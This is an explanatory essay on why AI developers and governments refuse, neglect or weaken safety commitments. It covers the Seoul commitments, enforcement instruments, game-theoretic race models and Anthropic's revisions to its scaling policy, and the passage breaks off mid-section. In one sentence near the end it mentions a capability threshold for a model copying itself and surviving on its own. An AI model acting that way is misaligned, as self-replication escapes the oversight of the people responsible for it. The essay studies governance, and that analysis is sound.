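# Why companies and states refuse or abandon AI safety commitments

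## What counts as refusing or leaving AI governance?

AI governance consists of the promises, standards and laws that set how companies build and release artificial intelligence, and how states use and supervise it. Most of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable at the time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. Much of this governance rests on commitments, which are public promises by companies or states to follow a safety or security practice, whether or not anyone can enforce them.

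Some companies and governments are holdouts, meaning they stay out of commitments that comparable actors have joined. Others join but later do less than they promised, or change the promise.

### What companies and states promise

Five practices recur in the documents that developers sign. The first is testing before release, to check whether a new model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The second is protecting the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the safeguards the developer placed around it. The third is incident reporting, which means telling an authority or the public when a model has caused serious harm or come close to it. The fourth is outside evaluation by people who do not work for the company. The fifth is stopping the training or release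 of a model when the safeguards fall short. This could be the most expensive of the five, because the developer gives up revenue while its rivals carry on.

States promise to supervise developers at home, cooperate with other countries and sometimes restrain their own use of AI. For example, the signatories of a 2026 pledge on military AI affirmed human responsibility over AI-powered weapons and agreed to share information on national oversight where national security allowed it, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*.

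Most of the company promises appear together in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the start, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai followed in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. The full text is in an archive of AI governance documents, under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signer undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards they call for. Under the Seoul text the company must:

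- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company mitigates it;
- explain how its safeguards, including security controls for unreleased weights, will keep risk below those thresholds;
- say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold; and
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the line.

Signers also agreed to use internal and external red-teaming (paying people to attack a model to look for dangerous behaviour), assign responsibility for safety inside the company, and give governments more detail than they give the public.

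The Seoul commitments leave companies considerable discretion. Each company defines its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. It should consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate", and it may withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosure would do disproportionate damage. The commitments include no duty to report incidents to an authority, no inspecting body, no penalty and no procedure for leaving. They also let companies change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. A company could therefore lower its safeguards, explain why publicly and arguably still comply.

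### Who can enforce a promise

Five kinds of instrument carry these promises, and they differ mainly in who can do something about a breach.

Company safety frameworks are the oldest of the current instruments. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Unless a law provides otherwise, only the company that wrote a framework can enforce it, and the company can rewrite it at any time. Staff, customers and journalists can embarrass a company that breaches its framework.

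When companies make a joint pledge, the other signers and usually a host government also watch whether they keep it. Examples are the Seoul commitments and the newer White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the Accord's signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The six agreed to internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. An industry body could enforce future pledges. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees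 American brokers (AFP, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

Summit declarations are statements by governments. In the Seoul Declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their "common dedication" to international cooperation and dialogue on AI. No court or agency could find a state in breach of that pledge. Some later statements are more specific. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), but their statement did not create any binding rules.

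Codes attached to law fall between pledges and statutes. The main example is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A developer may decline to sign it but is still subject to the EU AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce. Signing is one way to show compliance with the Act, so a developer that refuses must show compliance another way.

Binding law is the only instrument that an actor cannot decline while staying in the market. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Each state's attorney general can seek penalties. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), such state laws now require transparency plans, critical incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. Congress was still considering a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in October 2026.

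Voluntary and legal commitments overlap. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that legislators in California, New York and Brussels built on the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance document for its statutory duties alongside its voluntary policy, so a company can loosen its voluntary policy without changing its legal duties. General law can also apply to voluntary promises. The US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. That investigation does not enforce the Accord, but a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have could in principle face a deception claim.

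### Four forms of disengagement

Disengagement from a commitment takes four forms.

An actor counts as never joining if it stays out of a commitment that comparable actors have accepted. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the pledge on military AI mentioned above, but the United States and China did not.

Joining without performing means signing a commitment and then not keeping it. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) discussed that report a month later.

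Weakening a commitment means rewriting it so that it requires less or applies only under new conditions. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its framework's pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

An actor formally exits a commitment when it announces that the commitment no longer binds it. The clearest examples come from outside AI. The United States, for instance, left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020 through the treaty's withdrawal procedure. Few actors have formally exited voluntary AI pledges. The update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page, last changed in February 2025, records companies joining and none leaving. This is roughly what one would expect. A signer that has lost interest in a pledge without penalties gains nothing by renouncing it, since renouncing it makes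 headlines and quietly neglecting it mostly does not. Counting formal exits will therefore understate how many actors have disengaged.

The classification applies to one actor and one text at a time, because a company can fulfill one pledge and ignore another. States are also harder to classify when one text follows another. The United States had endorsed an earlier, more modest document on military AI before it declined the 2026 pledge. It never joined the new pledge and it stepped back from the series of summits, but neither amounts to formally leaving the earlier document.

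### Why the forms are hard to tell apart

A revision may correct a bad rule. Williams and Freund point out that when a policy requires a pause or very costly safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has a reason not to declare that the model has crossed it. Removing the automatic requirement could make the developer's reporting more honest, but it would also free the developer to proceed with a dangerous model. The developer will naturally emphasize the first effect.

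Signing a commitment may not require a company to change anything. A company that already tests its models gives up very little by promising to test them, and if the promise has no deadline, the company cannot be late in keeping it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026 and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). If CeSIA is right, a company that did not sign would have lost some goodwill, but the public would have lost little protection.

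A company that doesn't sign a commitment may therefore have better safety practices than one that does. Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, while Mistral signed it. Yet an undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes Meta among the companies with a published safety framework and Mistral among the Seoul signers that had not produced one. Even so, a published framework is only weak evidence of what a company's engineers do when they release a model.

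Lateness can also be mistaken for refusal. Nvidia was on the same METR list as a signer without a framework, so it could have been classed as joining without performing, but by December 2025 METR counted it among the twelve companies that had one.

### What evidence separates revision from retreat

The first step is to compare the dated versions of a commitment. This shows whether a trigger has been removed, whether a duty has become a goal, and whether a competitor clause has been added, which makes a developer's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. Such a clause can be easy to miss. Anthropic's earlier policies had one in a footnote, and many readers took the company's pause pledge to be unconditional.

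Small differences in wording decide what counts as a breach. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the Accord's signers had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of that month. They also "will aim to have" a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A signer that has not hired an auditor by the end of December will clearly have breached its commitment, but one that misses the January date for the board review can say it only committed to aim for that date.

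Practice before and after the change also matters, because conduct can move in the opposite direction from the written commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections when it dropped the pause pledge. Nine months later, it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The later conduct counts against a simple story of retreat, but it does not restore the pledge, because the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

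The third kind of evidence is the reason the actor gave at the time, which is stronger evidence than a reason given later, when the actor knows how the decision turned out. An actor that is correcting a bad rule should be able to name the defect and show what now covers the same risk. If it names only the rule's burden, it is more likely to be retreating. Stated reasons still need checking against other pressures on the actor. Anthropic cited competition and the political climate for its February change. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company faced a Pentagon ultimatum over a $200 million contract that same week, and that it was unclear whether the two were connected.

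"Weakening" describes a change to the text of a commitment. Judging whether the change was also a retreat requires evidence of what the company or state did in practice and why it changed the text, and a weakening can turn out to be justified.

Companies and governments that decline or loosen commitments often point to their rivals. Race dynamics are the pressure to trade safety for speed when an actor's reward depends on being ahead of others. A month of extra testing hurts a developer more if a competitor spends that month winning its customers, and a state that restricts its military AI may worry about an adversary that does not. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans,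 described governments as caught between responsible restrictions and the fear of limiting themselves against adversaries. Slowing down does not automatically bring a penalty, though. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is one market reaction to one company's announcement, but it conflicts with the assumption that investors always punish delay.

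## Why would an actor that wants safety refuse to commit to it?

A developer can want every AI company to be careful and still decline to promise that it will be careful itself. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows how this can happen without anyone being reckless. Researchers have used it since 2013 to model AI races. The models' conclusions sometimes contradict each other, mostly because their assumptions differ about what winning is worth, what a developer gives up to be safe, whom an accident would hurt and what rivals know about each other.

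### Two games and one changed number

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each play safe or play fast. Playing safe means testing a model thoroughly and holding it back if the tests go badly, and playing fast means skipping some of that work. Payoffs measure how good each outcome is for a developer, counting everything it cares about, including safety. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B plays safe | B plays fast |
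|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A plays fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Playing fast gets A 4 instead of 3 if B plays safe, and 1 instead of 0 if B plays fast, so A plays fast either way. B has the same payoffs and also plays fast, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes coordination failures like this as preventing collective action even when everyone agrees on the problem.

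An unenforceable promise does not change the outcome, because B earns more by playing fast even if it trusts A completely, and A knows this. A developer that signed and meant it would be accepting the payoff of 0 for being careful against a fast rival, so declining to sign may be more honest. A penalty of more than 1 for playing fast would solve the problem, because playing fast would then pay less than the 3 earned by being careful with a careful rival, and less than the 0 earned by being careful with a fast one.

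The game changes if a developer that plays fast against a careful rival gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because its lead would not last.

| | B plays safe | B plays fast |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A plays fast | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. A now prefers to play safe against a safe rival, since 3 beats 2, but still prefers to play fast against a fast one, since 1 beats 0. Its choice depends on its expectations. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will play safe. On average:

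- playing safe is worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p;
- playing fast is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p.

Playing safe is at least as good for A as the alternative when 3p ≥ 1 + p, which means p ≥ 1/2. So A plays safe only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to play safe too.

If the payoff for playing fast against a careful rival rises from 2 to 2.5, playing fast is worth 1 + 1.5p, and the threshold rises to 2/3. If A thought B had a 60% chance of playing safe, A would have cooperated before but would not now, even though it cares about safety just as much. In general, if that payoff is T, the threshold is 1/(4 − T). At T = 3, A would have to be certain that B would play safe, and above 3 the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

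In an assurance game, a signer that trusts the others wants to keep its word, so a voluntary pledge without penalties can succeed if it makes each signer more confident about the rest. One would expect such a player to write a competitor clause, which promises safety for as long as rivals are safe too. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma could write the same clause to get credit for a promise it never expects to keep, so the clause alone doesn't show which game its author is playing.

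In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. These conditions fit the tables closely. High trust means a high p. Larger shared gains from cooperation raise the 3, and larger shared losses from a free-for-all lower the 1. Smaller gains from cheating lower the 4 or the 2. Smaller losses for a developer that cooperates alone raise the 0, which can be surprisingly effective. If the careful developer in the assurance game gets 0.5 instead of 0 when its rival plays fast, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Lowering the threshold as much by making cheating less attractive would require cutting its payoff from 2 to 1.

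### How much safety a leader can afford

The tables treat the two developers as equals and give them only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops both simplifications. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

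A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The laggard can overtake only by setting its own safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard's options are as follows:

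- overtaking gives it a successful AI with probability just under s − Δ, so it is worth slightly less than s − Δ;
- conceding is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the laggard values that success at 1 − e.

The laggard concedes when s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1, without the laggard overtaking it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for the top team.

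With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Conceding is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the laggard. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so it gains nothing by trying. If enmity rises to 1 while the lead and both teams' skill stay the same, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

The same payoffs show why each team might want or refuse an agreement. Suppose that at enmity 0.5 both teams could bind themselves to total safety. The leader would still win and would get 1 instead of 0.4, while the laggard would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. Both should want the agreement, but if only the leader keeps it, the laggard can set its safety just under 0.8, win the race and get almost 0.8. A leader that cannot check on the laggard therefore has good reason to stay out. At enmity 1 the laggard gets nothing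 with or without the agreement, so it has no reason to join. Better inspection could fix only the leader's refusal, though an outside observer might not realize this from the refusals alone.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider more teams and different levels of knowledge. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ = 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
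|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Extra teams raise the risk whenever capabilities are public or completely unknown. The leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer in a crowded field, so its lead allows for fewer precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can raise or lower the risk. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 56% to 72%. At µ = 4, the same change lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

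An AI race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. It is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help it. But when there is little enmity between teams and capability has little effect on who wins, the race is sometimes safer if everyone's capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own.

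These results depend on the assumptions that the winner takes all and that the smallest advantage in score decides who wins. If coming second were nearly as good as winning, say at e = 0.2, a lead of 0.2 would allow total safety. Askell and colleagues doubt that being first is always so valuable. Later entrants can use the leader's research, learn from how the market responds and face clearer regulation, and some business research finds that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no finish line. In an endless race, companies would still feel pressure to hurry while the gaps between them were small, but a company with a large lead would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

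The effect of extra competitors also appears outside this model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

### Short races and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds of development. In each round, the teams share income from their existing products, and the first team to finish the last round takes a large prize. Safe teams pay a cost in every round. Unsafe teams skip that cost and work v times as fast as safe ones, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The probability of this setback is r for a team that is always unsafe.

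Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best move. They then compare the behaviour that spreads with the behaviour that would give the population the highest average payoff.

In a short race, the prize is so large that the other payoffs hardly matter. Two safe teams each expect half of it. Two unsafe teams also expect half each, but they reach it v times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − r. The safe pair therefore does better when 1 > v(1 − r), or r > 1 − 1/v.

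Unsafe behaviour can spread because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Han and colleagues work out which behaviour is more likely to take over by adding up what each earns against safe and unsafe opponents. In units of half the prize, a safe team earns 1 against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team earns 2v(1 − r) against a safe team and v(1 − r) against an unsafe one, for a total of 3v(1 − r). Safety spreads only when 1 > 3v(1 − r), or r > 1 − 1/(3v).

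For v = 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Below a setback risk of 0.33, everyone cuts corners and the teams are better off for it. Above 0.78, the risk is high enough that teams are careful on their own. In between, all the teams would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. In a short race, their model supports regulation to slow teams down only in this zone. As the number of teams increases, the zone grows until careful behaviour no longer spreads at any level of risk, because a large group is likely to contain at least one team that cuts corners and wins.

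Adding up the payoffs this way connects the model to the assurance game. In that game, playing safe earns 3 + 0 and playing fast earns 2 + 1. The totals are equal, which is why the threshold was exactly 1/2. At 2.5, playing fast has the higher total.

This argument works only if safety slows a team down, but the delay can be small. If unsafe teams are only 1% faster, the dilemma zone runs from 0.01 to 0.67, because even a tiny lead wins the entire prize. If safety causes no delay, safe and unsafe teams finish together and share the prize, so an unsafe team's only advantage is the costs it saved, which it must weigh against the risk of a setback. A policy that speeds up testing without eliminating the delay might therefore help less than hoped, at least where the winner takes everything.

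Long races work differently because the final prize is far away and teams earn most of their money from the individual rounds. Careful teams usually prevail, partly because they can answer unsafe play with unsafe play in the next round. The chance of detecting unsafe play matters more than speed. Han and colleagues find that when setbacks are unlikely, teams can even choose safety when they would all earn more without it. For example, if two teams split a round income of 4, safety costs each team 1 and there is no monitoring, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2 each before setbacks. The pair therefore does better with safety only if the setback risk exceeds one half.

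"Welfare" in that last result means the average payoff of the teams in the race, so the result should not count as a general argument against AI regulation. When Han and colleagues let setbacks spread to other teams, the short-race boundaries did not change, while teams in long races became more willing to take risks. But an AI system that released a pathogen or disabled a hospital would hurt people outside the race, and counting them would make safety worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

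*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) varies the set-up by placing teams of unequal influence in networks. It again finds that the best behaviour for the group depends on how long the race lasts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a related two-company game in a behavioural experiment.

### Races between states

Governments have some of the same incentives as companies, with higher stakes and usually more secrecy. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, start from the model of Armstrong and colleagues but let luck play a part. Each state's score is still its capability minus its safety. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

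exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The number m measures the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a higher score leads to victory. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% of the time at m = 10, and is almost certain to win at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, so the earlier result is the limiting case of this one.

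The more decisive a race is, the more risk states usually take in it. Cutting corners makes little sense if it barely changes the odds of winning, so states in an uncertain race tend to be careful. A government can therefore refuse safety commitments because of its beliefs about the technology, whether or not they are correct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a US commission's 2024 recommendation of a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. An official who believes that the race is this decisive will see restraint as giving up a great deal. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the American belief in such a race could help create one.

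*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes up the same point with a model of two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. It argues that self-interest could favour the moratorium. Racing while the rival pauses raises a country's chance of winning, but by less when technological uncertainty is higher. For evenly matched countries in the model, the racer's chance of winning is 82% when uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale) and 54% when it is high (1.0). In either case, the racer accepts a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1. Some governments might accept that reduction in safety to raise their chance of winning by 32 percentage points, but few would want to do so for a gain of four.

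Emery-Xu and colleagues also revise the earlier finding that it is dangerous for competitors to know each other's capabilities. States that learn this may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners to win. The second effect is stronger in a highly decisive race, so secrecy is safer there, while openness is safer in a less decisive one. In their main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of m = 6.

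The researchers illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", but gave no proof. American planners believed they were behind and built quickly. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear programme hidden and did not set off a race. These cases make the theory easier to picture but don't test it, because the researchers chose them and the missile numbers measure how fast the United States built, not how much safety it gave up.

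The Manhattan Project fits the model more closely, because the physicists could name a specific danger. Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results openly. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed and the race looked winnable. The United States spent heavily and eventually tested the bomb while some physicists were still worried. Fear of Germany was an important reason for the hurry, but it can't be the only one. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was apparent.

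Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states can free-ride, relying on each other's caution while taking less themselves. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state controls only part of the total risk and gains less from its own caution. When the two states contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its capability, each chooses about 55% of the safety it would have chosen in the basic model, unless it was already at the maximum. They also find that a state that cares a great deal about disasters lowers its own safety when it races against one that cares less.

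In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe add time to the race model. States learn more about a technology as the race goes on, and choose whether to deploy it now or wait until they understand its risks. Close races are the most dangerous when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, because the laggard then leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues also find close races the most dangerous when capabilities are public. But a capable and very hostile laggard has little hope of winning by waiting, so it deploys the technology it has despite the risks. If it catches up, the danger falls, because it can then wait.

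If this is right, a state's refusal to accept limits may depend more on its position in the race than on its general attitude to safety. A state that is behind might see a proposed pause, perhaps correctly, as an attempt to lock in the leader's advantage.

Stafford and colleagues also warn about risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks once something seems safer. For example, two rival states might each have a military AI system with a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If both leave their systems unused, the risk is zero. If researchers then cut the chance to 15%, both states might accept that risk and deploy their systems. The chance of at least one disaster would then be about 28%, assuming the systems fail independently. Safety research is unambiguously good where states were going to deploy the technology anyway.

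### Shared harm and hidden conduct

Most of these models assume that a disaster hurts everyone in the race, which affects whether a developer gains by waiting. Ordinary investment theory advises a firm to delay an expensive, irreversible step when the result is very uncertain, and to delay longer when it could lose more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that such theories usually assume a firm can lose only what it invests. A catastrophe could cause greater losses, and one caused by a rival would also harm a firm that had waited. A developer that expects others to go ahead regardless may conclude that pausing gives up the prize and leaves most of the danger in place.

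That conclusion depends on how the developer expects its rivals to respond. If its pause would make them pause too, waiting does reduce the danger, and the developer is back in something like an assurance game. Making each racer bear the harm from its own accidents doesn't remove the problem either. In the basic model of Han and colleagues, a setback harms only the team that suffers it, yet there is still a dilemma zone because the winner's prize is enough to create one. A team's own risk of a setback keeps it careful only when that risk is high enough.

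Most of the models also leave out any way for rivals to observe each other's behaviour, as distinct from their capabilities. Learning that a competitor is close behind can make a developer hurry, but learning that the competitor is running its safety tests raises p, the confidence that cooperation needs. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could have a different effect where agreements are possible, since each state could then make its restraint depend on the other's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms advance under a common risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace together.

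Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. A government in an assurance game may therefore refuse a pledge simply because it can't tell whether others are keeping it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one proposed remedy, a bargain in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

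### When safety wins customers

So far we have treated safety as a cost that only conscience or fear could justify, but in many industries safety also attracts customers. We can add this to the prisoner's dilemma by assuming that customers can tell which developers are careful, and that when only one of the two is, business worth 1.5 moves to that developer.

| | B plays safe | B plays fast |
|---|---|---|
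| A plays safe | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| A plays fast | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Playing safe now gives each developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does: 3 rather than 2.5, or 1.5 rather than 1. Neither developer needs to trust the other, and committing to safety only binds a developer to what it would have done anyway. In this example, any shift worth more than 1 is enough to make safety the better choice. A shift of 0.5 would make cheating less profitable, but the developers would still face a prisoner's dilemma.

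Askell and colleagues describe several incentives for companies to make their products safe. Buyers will pay less for a product they know is dangerous, and a serious failure damages the company's reputation and may lead to lawsuits or new regulation. Staff also care about what their company's systems do to people. But the researchers judge that these incentives are weaker for AI than for most products, because few customers can evaluate a complex model, just as few airline passengers can evaluate the software that flies the plane. If buyers can't tell which systems are safer, a developer gains little by spending money on safety, though outside testing or clear product labels could help.

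Even customers with better information would have little incentive to pay for other people's safety. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the buyer. They also cite Microsoft's call to regulate facial recognition, a technology for which safeguards against misuse might cost a company more than they earn it. A firm that buys a chatbot for its call centre will pay for accurate answers, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon.

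## Which companies have weakened promises they had made?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each rewritten a published promise so that it requires less of them, and OpenAI reportedly failed to deliver computing power it had promised to safety research. Anthropic's case is the easiest to follow because the company keeps its old policies online and logs the revisions on the same page (Anthropic, 2026). Some revisions tightened the policy, and Anthropic gave sensible reasons for several that loosened it.

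### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, where "scaling" means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and listed the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". This limit is absolute, meaning that it applies even if a rival has already released a more dangerous model.

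The 2023 text had one exception, which Williams and Freund quote. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", which would not have included losing customers to a competitor. One example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it.

Version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024, greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The other developer did not have to be malicious, and no catastrophe had to be near. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

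After the 2024 update, Anthropic's promise to pause depended on what its rivals did, but the company did little to publicize this. In the changelog reprinted in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic described the update as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its list of "the most notable changes" omits the competitor clause, which helps explain why so many readers missed it.

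Anthropic also relaxed several testing rules in 2024. It extended the promised interval between full rounds of evaluations from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, only further tests. The company dropped a required sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and the danger threshold. By then, it had reviewed its own record and found that it had not fully followed some of these rules. One round of evaluations was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

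Most of these changes look like corrections to rules that Anthropic wrote before it had tried to follow them, though a company that breaks its own rule and then removes it deserves some suspicion. Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself and named a defect in each rule. For example, the three-month schedule had pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them, and nobody yet knew how to measure a sixfold buffer with confidence. The same update added a new threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

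Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025 is harder to judge. Its ASL-3 security standard sets out how the company protects model weights once a model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Before the change, the standard explicitly excluded only attacks by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded attacks by all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

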